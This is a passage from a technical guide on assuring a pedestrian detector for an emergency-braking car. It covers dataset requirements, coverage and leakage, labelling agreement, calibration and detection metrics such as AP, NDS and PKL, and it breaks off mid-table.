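An undefined object class can make a poor detector look good. Suppose a test includes 10,000 encounters, 50 of them with wheelchair users, and the detector misses ten wheelchair users and one other person. Those 11 misses are far above the target. If the team decides afterwards that "pedestrian" means someone on foot, the detector has one miss in 9,950 encounters and is almost exactly on target, but the car is no safer. Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement is somewhat open to this kind of redefinition because it asks for pedestrians "of a type that may use crossings on UK roads", although they did notice that JAAD contained no people with disabilities.

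A team can also base a target on the model's current performance. A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement is to justify any loss of performance by a more important improvement elsewhere. This is a reasonable rule for choosing between two versions, but both may be unsafe. If the present detector misses one encounter in 500 and the team adopts that as its limit, the detector is certain to pass, but the limit is not based on the risk to pedestrians. The team can check a target by asking whether it could have justified the figure before training the model.

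When a detector can't meet a target derived from the hazard, the maker can still change the car or its ODD. Lowering the speed to 30 km/h on the same wet road cuts the stopping distance from 26 metres to 11, so the ten frames begin at 14 metres instead of 31. At that distance an adult is about 120 pixels tall, more than twice the previous height.

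## Building the datasets and training the model

The braking car's requirement specifies whom the detector must find, at what distance and how often it may fail. The network learns from labelled images rather than directly from this text, so developers have to express the requirement through the images they choose and the labels they attach. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore defines a separate life cycle for the dataset, with written requirements and tests.

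### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe six stages. The examples below apply them to the braking car.

| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives what the data must contain from the AI safety requirements and the ODD | Include pedestrians 31 metres away, in rain, under street lighting |
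| Design | Plans the sources, sensors, labels and accompanying records | Film through the production windscreen, and stage the rarest scenes |
| Implementation | Collects, cleans and labels the data | Drive the routes and annotate the selected video |
| Verification | Checks the data against the written requirements | Count the wheelchair users at 31 metres |
| Validation | Checks that the data suit their intended use | Train a trial detector and examine whom it misses |
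| Maintenance | Updates the data as conditions change | Film again after a change of camera |

"Validation" in this table concerns only the data.

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety analysis during the first three stages. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through the plan with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the braking car, these might lead them to consider data with no wheelchair users at night, or boxes in the wrong place. In fault tree analysis, they start from a hazard and work back to its possible causes in the data. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from a fault and work forward to its effects. For example, if annotators skip everyone less than 40 pixels tall, the network may learn to ignore children at 31 metres, who appear about 35 pixels tall. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for harmful interactions,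 such as retraining on images that no longer match the cameras in the cars.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend combining all four methods. That would be thorough but demanding. They acknowledge that HAZOP takes a lot of expert labour and that STPA produces more scenarios than a team can easily rank.

Compressing images for storage can affect safety. Abbaspour and colleagues report that compression often leaves average accuracy unchanged, but a distant child covers so few pixels that compression might make the child harder to detect without noticeably changing the average. They recommend compressing the training, development and test sets in the same way and testing rare safety-critical cases separately.

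### A worked case without a real dataset

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate verification with three requirements. The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames. The training and development sets must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. Annotated pedestrians must be no more than 70% hidden.

They check the second requirement on seven hypothetical datasets. Three with between 11,000 and 15,000 fully annotated images pass, and three with fewer than 10,000 fail. The last has 11,000 images but fails because 1,500 of them have no annotations. For the third requirement, they test values just above and below 70%, plus a label of exactly 70% that an annotator determined incorrectly. They also use engineers' experience to guess likely errors, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, and propose simulating such scenes for the test set.

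The case shows how to write requirements that a program can check and that engineers can trace back to the AI safety requirements. The 1,500 unlabelled images are a realistic fault, and such a check would find them before training. But the case has no measured dataset or trained model, so it can't show that passing these checks leads to a safer detector.

The requirements are also weak. At 30 frames per second, 2,200 successive frames last 73 seconds and could all show the same street. Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but give no calculation. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would satisfy the 70% limit, and no annotator can reliably tell 69.9% occlusion from 70.1%. Requiring a minimum number of encounters in each of several broad occlusion bands would be more useful.

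### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building the safety case for a learned component. It sets out four criteria for data.

**Relevance** is how well the data match the place of use. A vehicle's training images should come from a camera position like the one on the finished vehicle, which excludes aerial views. If a team films from an experimental car or reuses old recordings, it has to document why the data are still valid.

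**Completeness** is how much of the operating domain the data cover. One example requirement is that the data include images taken at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting.

**Accuracy** mostly concerns labels. If the detector must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, annotators need to know which part of the body to mark as a pedestrian's position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the point closest to the roadway, which is sensible for a braking system because that part enters the car's path first.

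**Balance** is how the examples are distributed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male. The braking car's data would be unbalanced if nearly all the pedestrians were adults in daylight, even with equal numbers of pedestrians and empty scenes.

AMLAS requires teams to justify any gap between the data and these requirements. It accepts, for instance, that filming a young child crossing in front of a fast car is not practicable. The justification explains why the images are missing, but the team still needs other evidence that the car will brake for the child.

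Hawkins and colleagues also require separate verification data that the developers never see. The people who collect these data look for realistic ways to make the model fail, especially combinations of difficult conditions. The data are kept hidden because a developer who sees a failure can add that image to the training set, fixing that one case but not the wider problem. But a deliberately difficult test set gives a poor estimate of the miss rate on the road, so the maker also needs a test set with known proportions of easy and difficult encounters.

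### Covering 540 combinations

Completeness is easier to judge when the team divides the ODD into a countable set of conditions. An illustrative division for the braking car has five attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, dusk, street lighting | 3 |
| Weather | Dry, wet road after rain, light rain, moderate rain | 4 |
| Road | Residential street, shopping street, main road | 3 |
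| Pedestrian | Walking adult, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle, person crouching or sitting | 5 |
| Occlusion | Fully visible, less than half hidden, at least half hidden | 3 |

This gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 540 combinations. A team could photograph every value in five well-chosen scenes, but a detector that works well in rain and with wheelchair users may still fail to detect a wheelchair user in rain. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) note that accidents often involve several conditions at once, such as a white truck that a camera failed to recognise against a bright sky. They propose measuring a dataset by the combinations it contains, a method borrowed from software testing.

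The simplest such measure is whether every pair of values occurs in at least one scene. The table has 128 pairs, and each scene covers ten of them because five attributes form ten pairs. Covering all the pairs takes at least 20 scenes, since the five pedestrian types and four weathers form 20 pairs and each scene can show only one of those. Covering every group of three values takes at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 scenes.

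Twenty scenes are far too few to train or test a detector, so pair coverage is only a minimum. Thirty examples of each of the 540 full combinations would total 16,200, and these should be separate encounters, not successive frames of the same one. Even then, a detector that misses 1 in 100 people in a given combination would probably miss none of the thirty.

Ordinary driving won't provide enough examples to fill the table. Suppose that 10% of encounters happen at dusk, 5% happen in moderate rain, 0.5% involve a wheelchair user, 10% involve someone at least half hidden, and a third happen on main roads. If these conditions were independent, all five would coincide once in 1.2 million encounters on average, so collecting thirty examples would take 36 million encounters. The maker would have to stage or simulate some of these scenes.

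The table also covers only the attributes its author listed. Adding clothing with three levels of contrast would triple the total to 1,620 combinations and 48,600 examples. Hawkins and colleagues reach 16,856 combinations for a traffic-sign detector with only four attributes, and accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They recommend identifying the gaps and arguing why each is tolerable. AIST's trial with magnetic tiles suggests that lists of these gaps will be long.

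### Matching the conditions on the road

ISO/PAS 8800 treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties. A dataset could have thirty examples of each of the 540 combinations and still be nothing like normal traffic. Aviation makes the same distinction, and most existing work in that field addresses completeness, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

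Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how far a dataset departs from the conditions of use. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

D = ½ · Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

Here πₖ is the share of the dataset in category *k*, and θₖ is that category's share in real operation. Suppose a dataset is 70% dry daylight, 10% rainy daylight and 20% night, while the real shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Then D = ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. D is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the dataset and real operation have no categories in common.

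The real shares are uncertain because they come from limited observations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore start from a range of prior assumptions and report an interval. As a simplified example, suppose 6 of 100 recorded encounters took place in rain at night, and earlier estimates of this share ranged from 2% to 20%. If the team gives each earlier estimate the weight of 20 observations, the combined estimate ranges from 5.3% to 8.3%. With 60 out of 1,000 encounters, the range narrows to 5.9% to 6.3%, because the prior assumptions matter less.

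A small distance D does not guarantee a safe dataset. If wheelchair users account for 0.5% of encounters and the dataset has none but otherwise matches perfectly, D is only 0.005. The worked example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues is deliberately simple, with five attributes of two values each, and doesn't relate D to a detector's miss rate.

The choice of real shares also matters, because the braking car's target applies only to encounters in which the car needs to brake, and poor light is more common in those. A team can build a balanced test set with plenty of difficult cases and then weight the results by the shares in dangerous encounters. This is better than making the test set mimic ordinary traffic, which would leave few examples of the people most at risk.

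### WMG's proposal to the UN working party

Regulators have begun to consider such measures. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, submitted *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) to GRVA, the World Forum's working party on automated and connected vehicles. The proposal was on the agenda for GRVA's session of 22–25 September 2025, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it among the documents for the UN AI group's meeting on 2 October.

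The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes the underlying method, OASISS, which WMG developed with the self-driving company Wayve. An assessor first checks whether the data are complete, then whether they reflect how often each condition occurs where the system will operate. Finally, the developer can explain why the system is safe despite any remaining gaps.

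The completeness check also covers conditions outside the ODD. If a system isn't designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows, the assessor checks that the datasets include snowy scenarios. This would help with the braking car, whose ODD excludes snow but whose camera recognises snow unreliably.

*OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a blog post by MATT3R, which sells driving data, adds that OASISS scores each required element as present or absent. It also covers details that an ODD usually omits, such as how reflective a pedestrian's clothing is.

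The method gives authorities something specific to inspect, which Germany and the United Kingdom said they lacked. But the university claims too much when it says the framework will determine whether a self-driving product is safe enough for the real world. The checks assess scenarios, and a network trained on a good set of scenarios can still perform badly. The third step also lets a developer argue that a gap doesn't matter, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer. OASISS is more useful for finding missing data than for deciding whether a product is safe enough.

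### Labelling rules and agreement checks

Two annotators who draw boxes around the same partly hidden woman will disagree unless a written rule tells them whether to include the part they can't see. The rules for the braking car also have to cover people in doorways, reflections in shop windows, life-sized advertisements and someone getting out of a parked car. They should set a minimum size for labelled people that is smaller than a child appears at 31 metres. Annotators can mark an indistinct crowd as a region to ignore, but someone should check how much of the data falls into such regions, because many missed detections can go uncounted there.

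In double labelling, two people annotate the same images independently. A third person settles their disagreements, and the team clarifies the labelling rule when the same kind of disagreement recurs. Labelling everything twice is expensive. A maker might double-label the whole test set but only a sample of the training set, because a wrong test label directly distorts the measured result.

Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two annotators examine 1,000 image patches. They agree that 80 show a pedestrian and that 880 do not, and each labels another 20 as pedestrians that the other does not. They agree on 96% of patches, but agree on only 80 of the 120 that either of them labelled as a pedestrian. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

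κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement pₒ is 0.96. Each annotator labels 10% of patches as pedestrians, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and κ is about 0.78. The team should calculate κ separately for small, dark and partly hidden figures, because the easy patches raise the average.

The way a team resolves disagreements between labellers can greatly affect a model's measured error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers replaced a majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels the specialists settled through adjudication. They don't say how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from fairer scoring.

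Agreement checks cannot reveal errors that both annotators make. If both miss a man in a dark coat beside a hedge, their labels still agree. Showing them later frames, in which he steps into the light, can help them notice him.

Software now does some of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a finding that SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images and video, reduced manual effort by up to 33–36% with nearly the same accuracy as manual labels. But if the labelling software and the detector both miss a man in a dark coat, he will be missing from both the training data and the list of errors. People should therefore label at least part of the test set without seeing the software's suggestions.

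### How information leaks between datasets

Suppose a team randomly assigns 80% of its video frames to training and 20% to testing. A pedestrian who crosses the street in three seconds appears in 90 frames, so about 72 end up in the training set and 18 in the test set. Any test frame between the first and last has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one neighbouring frame in the training set. The detector has already learned from almost the same image, so its test score is weak evidence of how well it would detect someone new.

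Splitting by drive is better, because all the frames from one drive go into the same set. But a second drive along the same street may include the same parked cars, shop signs and lamp posts. The network might learn that a particular post is not a person, which won't help it with a similar post elsewhere.

Splitting by place prevents this by keeping whole districts or towns out of training. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study by Lilja and colleagues of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, which repeat locations across their training, development and test data. Lilja and colleagues re-evaluated methods for online mapping, in which a network estimates the layout of lanes and road edges from sensor data. When they split the data geographically, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best no longer looked reliable.

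The drop would probably be smaller for pedestrian detection, because a road's layout stays the same between visits while the people on it change. But the background still affects false alarms, and a detector may find people more easily against walls that appeared in its training data. The maker can measure the effect by scoring the same detector on familiar and unfamiliar streets.

Another way to check for leakage is to search for near-duplicate images. Abbaspour and colleagues describe work on the KITTI and Cirrus datasets that used perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short code that changes little when the image changes little. Similar codes in the training and test sets indicate possible leakage. This works well for neighbouring frames but is likely to miss the same street filmed from the opposite direction.

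Abbaspour and colleagues suggest stratified random sampling, which keeps the proportions of each condition similar across the sets. This is safe only if the team samples whole places or drives, because sampling individual frames would bring back the original problem. Among public datasets, they found only partial evidence that KITTI's sets are independent, and none in the descriptions of nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. A maker that reuses these data should therefore check the locations itself.

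### Training that another engineer can repeat

Makers could all document and compare their training runs in the same way, even though no standard can determine which network will detect pedestrians best. For each run, a team can save the exact list of images and labels, the code, the settings and the software versions. If a new detector misses more children than the old one, engineers can use these records to check whether the data, the code or the settings changed, rather than guess.

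Even with identical inputs, training usually involves chance. Random numbers, generated from a value called the seed, determine the network's starting parameters and the order of the images. Suppose five runs with different seeds miss 1.8%, 2.4%, 1.9%, 2.9% and 2.0% of pedestrians on the development set. The average is 2.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 percentage points. If an engineer then changes the network and a single run misses 1.7%, the improvement may be due to chance. She should train the new version with several seeds too.

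The maker installs only one of these five networks in the car, so that network has to pass the test itself. A good average over the five runs isn't enough, because the installed network could be the worst of the five.

The team should select the network and its confidence threshold using only the development set, and freeze both before anyone runs the network on the test set. If the network fails and developers study the missed pedestrians to improve it, those images become development data and the next version needs a new test set. The same problem affects public test sets that many teams use repeatedly.

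Many detectors start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of general images. This reduces the amount of driving data needed, but the collection may include public images that the team later uses for testing. The team should record the model's source and exact version, and avoid testing on public images that might have been in its training data. It should also control the versions of its labelling tools and image-processing software, because an update can shift bounding boxes or change colours even when the detector's code stays the same.

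### Calibrating the detector's confidence

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the boxes to which a pedestrian detector assigns a confidence of about 0.9, roughly 90% should contain a pedestrian. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the real share might be only 75%. This overconfidence matters when tracking software combines evidence from several frames or sensors and treats each confidence value as a probability.

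Engineers can measure the mismatch by sorting the boxes into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in group *b* and N is the total. If 400 of 1,000 boxes have an average confidence of 0.9 but only 75% of those are correct, and the other 600 are perfectly calibrated, the error is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

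A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide the network's raw score by a number *T*, chosen on the development set, before converting it to a probability. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes about 0.81. The ranking of the boxes stays the same, so the method doesn't find more pedestrians or remove false alarms unless the threshold also changes.

Good average calibration can also hide overconfidence at night, so the team should check calibration separately for each main condition. Calibration cannot help when the detector draws no box around someone, because there is then no confidence value to calibrate.

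### The machine-learning processes in Automotive SPICE 4.0

Car makers can use Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing development processes, to check how suppliers organise much of this work. The quality management centre of the German car industry association VDA maintains the scheme. Version 4.0, published in 2023, added four engineering processes for machine learning and one supporting process for data.

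| Process | Main task | What a supplier of the braking car's detector might show |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1, requirements analysis | Specify what the model and its data must achieve | The permitted miss rate at 31 metres, and the conditions the data must cover |
| MLE.2, architecture | Define the model and the software around it | The type of network, its input size and its limit on computing time |
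| MLE.3, training | Build the training and development sets and optimise the model | Records of each run and the reasons for choosing one network |
| MLE.4, model testing | Test the trained model and the version for deployment | Results from separate test data for both versions |
| SUP.11, data management | Collect, process and check the data | Labelling rules, quality checks and dataset versions |

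MLE.4's distinction between the trained and deployed versions is useful because engineers often simplify a network's arithmetic so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer. They may store each parameter with 8 bits instead of 32. This can lower the network's confidence in a faintly visible pedestrian to below the detection threshold, so testing only the trained version isn't enough.

Assessors rate each process on a capability scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the process achieves its purpose, at level 2 the supplier also plans and monitors the work, and at level 3 the supplier follows a standard process across its organisation. A car maker can require a particular level by contract, so the scheme is one of the easier ways to introduce common working practices.

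These levels apply to the supplier's processes, so they cannot be compared with ASILs or machinery performance levels. Two suppliers could both reach level 3 with detectors that miss very different numbers of pedestrians. Assessors can confirm that a supplier set a target, kept its test data separate and recorded the result, but the car maker still has to decide whether that result is good enough.

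## Choosing metrics and reference data

A car maker can judge whether a test result is good enough only if it knows what the number measures and what the testers compared the detector with. The braking car's target is one missed encounter in 10,000, but research papers mostly report composite scores, each calculated from thousands of detections.

### Criteria, scenarios and reference data

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides a perception test into criteria, scenarios and reference data. Criteria are what the system must achieve, and metrics express them in numbers. For the braking car, the criterion is the limit on missed encounters, one scenario might be a child crossing a wet street at dusk, and the reference data are the child's true position.

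They found no common methodology for carrying out such tests in the real world. Researchers had useful ideas for each part, but nobody had shown that the parts worked together. Suppose drone footage shows a child whom the car's camera cannot see because she is behind a van. If the testers take their list of people from the drone footage, the detector has missed her. If they use labels drawn on the car's own images, she isn't in the test, and the detector's miss rate is lower.

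Hoss and colleagues finished their literature search in autumn 2020. Since then, ISO 21448 has gone from a PAS to a full standard, and ISO has published ISO/PAS 8800, which still leaves metrics and thresholds to the developer. Researchers have also begun to check whether detection scores predict collisions in a simulator. Despite these developments, the review's main finding largely holds.

### Computing average precision

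Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. Software sorts the detector's boxes from most to least confident and recalculates both figures as it adds each box. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

Suppose a test has four labelled pedestrians and the detector reports five boxes:

| Box, in order of confidence | Correct? | Precision | Recall |
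|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | No | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | No | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each correct box adds 0.25 to recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes.

KITTI matches boxes with labels by their overlap, but *nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the driving dataset of that name, matches them by the distance between their centres on the ground. A pedestrian covers so little ground that a small position error can leave no overlap. *nuScenes* averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Matching by distance makes it easier to compare cameras with lidar, but the wider limits are much too loose for the braking car, which must not overestimate distance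 by more than half a metre. The 4-metre limit would not penalise a detector that places every pedestrian 3 metres too far away.

AP also covers thresholds the car will never use, since the maker has to choose one. mAP can also hide large differences between classes. In the *nuScenes* comparison, the lidar detector PointPillars had an mAP of 30.5% and the camera detector MonoDIS had 30.4%. But PointPillars had a much higher AP for pedestrians (59.7% against 37.0%) and a much lower one for bicycles (1.1% against 24.5%). Both detectors are old, but mAP still averages over classes in the same way.

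### The nuScenes detection score

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five kinds of error:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The errors concern position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. Any error above 1 counts as 1. If mAP is 0.60 and the five errors are 0.40, 0.25, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, subtracting each error from 1 and adding the results gives 3.35, so NDS is (5 × 0.60 + 3.35) / 10 = 0.635.

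Suppose a new version's mAP falls to 0.55 but its orientation error halves to 0.25. NDS is still 0.635, although the new version is worse at finding objects, which matters more for emergency braking than judging which way they face. Pedestrians are also only one of ten classes, so if their AP falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and nothing else changes, NDS falls by 0.005. The five errors cover only matched objects, so a pedestrian the detector misses adds nothing to the position error.

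*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still uses this formula, applying it to 6,019 labelled frames from 150 scenes. The labels are half a second apart, and a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. The ten frames in which the braking car must confirm a pedestrian could all fall between two labels. Testers can interpolate between labels, which worked well in the dataset team's preliminary analysis.

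*nuScenes* also defines two tracking measures that are more relevant to the braking car: the time from an object's appearance to its first detection, and the longest gap in its track. The benchmark averages both over all tracks, so a gap of several seconds can have little effect on the result if hundreds of others are short. A maker should also look at the worst values.

### A hundred near pedestrians

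In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, 100 are near the car and 900 are farther away. Detector A misses 50 of the far ones, and detector B misses 50 of the near ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians missed | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Far pedestrians missed | 50 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Recall, all pedestrians | 95% | 95% |
| Recall, near pedestrians | 100% | 50% |
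| Recall, far pedestrians | 94% | 100% |

If the two detectors also rank their correct boxes and false alarms in the same order, they have the same AP. Yet a car using B would fail to brake for half the people closest to it. Few real detectors are this bad at short range, because near pedestrians are larger in the image. A detector could have a milder form of this problem if its training data included few people so close that the edge of the image cut them off.

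The simplest remedy is to report recall separately by distance. The Waymo Open Dataset does this for objects within 30 metres, from 30 to 50 metres and beyond 50 metres, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022). The braking car has to confirm pedestrians between 31 and 26 metres, so its maker needs narrower bands. The maker also needs to separate people in or near the car's path from people on the far pavement. Splitting the results into smaller groups makes each recall figure less certain, so the test set has to be larger.

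### Weighting by distance, time and braking effort

Some metrics keep a single score but give dangerous errors more weight. One method weights each object by the inverse of its distance. If the near pedestrians are 15 metres away and the far ones 60 metres, each near pedestrian counts four times as much. Weighted recall is then 96% for detector A and 85% for detector B. This correctly ranks A above B, but the 85% still doesn't show that B misses half of the pedestrians at close range. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the person is in front of the car or beside it.

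Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. It assumes constant speeds, and it says little about how hard the car must brake. For a stationary pedestrian at distance *R*, rearranging the earlier stopping-distance formula gives the required deceleration:

a = v² / 2(R − vt)

A car that is two seconds from a collision and starts braking after a half-second delay has to brake at 4.6 m/s² from 50 km/h, but at only 1.4 m/s² from 15 km/h.

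*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures this effort directly. For a missed object, the metric is the hardest braking the object would have required while it went undetected. If the braking car misses a pedestrian until she is 20 metres away, it must brake at 7.4 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but not on a wet one. For a false alarm, the metric is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by its duration, which gives the speed lost.

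They tested three combinations of detector and tracker on cars and trucks in nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Ranking the systems by number of errors could also put them in the wrong order. On nuScenes, one system produced 36,239 false car tracks and another 40,172, but the first caused about 50% more unnecessary braking because its false tracks lasted longer.

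The method has serious flaws as a measure of danger. Its filter for possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path. It also counts an object as missed if the detector places it 2.1 metres from its true position, although a real car might cope with that error. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, not to certify safety.

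### The nearest edge of an object

Suppose a van is parked 20 metres ahead. One detector places it a metre too near and another a metre too far. Both have the same centre error and the same overlap with the label, but only the second makes the car brake too late.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric that reflects the difference. The predicted box should cover the whole labelled object when seen from the car. When seen from above, the box's nearest point and visible outer corners should be no farther from the car than the object's. A box that meets both conditions gets full marks, and the score falls as the uncovered area and excess distance grow.

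The metric can give full marks to a box that is much too large and much too near. A detector could improve its score by overstating the size and nearness of every object, which would make the car brake needlessly. Liao and colleagues therefore average the metric with NDS, and also offer a version of IoU that gives more weight to the part of the object nearest the car.

Nearest-edge metrics matter less for a pedestrian than for a van, because a pedestrian is only about half a metre deep. They matter more when the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle across the road, because the front wheel enters the car's path well before the centre of the bounding box does.

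### The change in the planned path

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, judge a detection error by how much it changes what the car would do. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given the objects around it. They run this planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) adds up the differences between the two predictions over the future time steps. At each step the difference is

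D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the car will be at position *x* given the labels, and Q(x) is the same probability given the detections. A perfect detector scores 0.

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two positions, before and beyond a crossing. The planner gives a 90% probability to stopping before the crossing when a pedestrian is on it, and 10% when no one is. If the detector misses the pedestrian, D = 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If it misses someone on the far pavement who doesn't affect the plan, D is 0.

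To compare PKL with human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS gave opposite rankings of which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, online workers agreed with PKL's ranking. This is moderate evidence that PKL matches human intuition. The workers judged short animations, and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

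PKL also varies with the driving situation in a way that mAP does not. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) reports that one detector had a PKL of 0.13 when the car was standing still and 1.35 when it was moving very slowly. The detector's mAP was about 0.5 in both cases.

But PKL gives a false alarm the same score as a missed pedestrian if the two change the plan equally. In the example, a phantom on an empty crossing also scores 1.76, although it causes only a needless stop, while missing a pedestrian could kill someone. The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing only results obtained with the same planner. Philion and colleagues' planner isn't given the car's route, so it may be unable to determine which way the car will turn at a junction. Users typically report the mean and median over all samples, as *Object criticality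 for safer navigation* (2024) explains, and a median can't reveal a dangerous error in one scene out of a hundred.

Formal rules can replace the planner. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes rules for how much distance a car must keep. A critical miss is then a situation that is dangerous under the rules but looks safe in the detector's output, and a critical false alarm is the reverse. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses RSS to find the zones where a missed object could lead to a collision, and also accounts for detection time. It cautions that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

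### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

A detection score is computed on recorded data, so the detector's errors cannot change what happens next. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well such scores predict driving performance in the open-source simulator CARLA. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They then ran each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in six simulated towns, with the same tracker, planner and controls.

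They then correlated each offline score with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions and traffic violations. The table gives the absolute values of these correlations, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
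|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by accuracy of orientation | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in final planned position | 0.703 | 0.653 |

Weighting AP by inverse distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Measures based on the planned path did worse than AP, though Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL itself.

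These results support using ordinary detection scores to compare designs during development, especially since scoring took four minutes and driving the routes took three days. They give less support for choosing between AP and NDS, because with only 16 detectors the small differences between the two metrics' correlations could easily be due to chance. Including half-trained detectors probably also strengthened the correlations by widening the range of quality. A correlation can't provide a pass mark either, because all 16 detectors could collide too often even if their scores correlated perfectly with their driving performance.

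Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work, in which the correlation with simulated collisions was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for NDS combined with their nearest-edge metric. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own metric. The gap between 0.699 here and 0.903 in Schreier and colleagues' study suggests that the correlation for AP depends heavily on the set-up.

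The evidence for whole driving systems is more mixed. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the average squared error in predicting an expert's actions correlated only very weakly with driving quality. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered more simulated towns and found even weaker correlations than earlier work, though giving more weight to errors in uncertain situations helped. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on two benchmarks. The overall offline score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation, but its collision component had only 0.45, partly because the simulated test also penalises slow driving.

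Schreier and colleagues tested lidar detectors in a self-driving car, and the other three studies tested driving systems, so none of these correlations applies directly to a camera that triggers emergency braking. The maker can use AP for pedestrians to compare early versions. For the safety claim, it should count missed encounters and needless stops exactly as its requirement defines them, and use braking effort to decide which failures to examine first.

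### Sources of reference data

To use any of these metrics, testers must know where people really were. Hoss and colleagues note that reference data only have to be closer to the truth than the output of the system under test. The table applies their main options for reference data to the braking car.

| Source | Useful for | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
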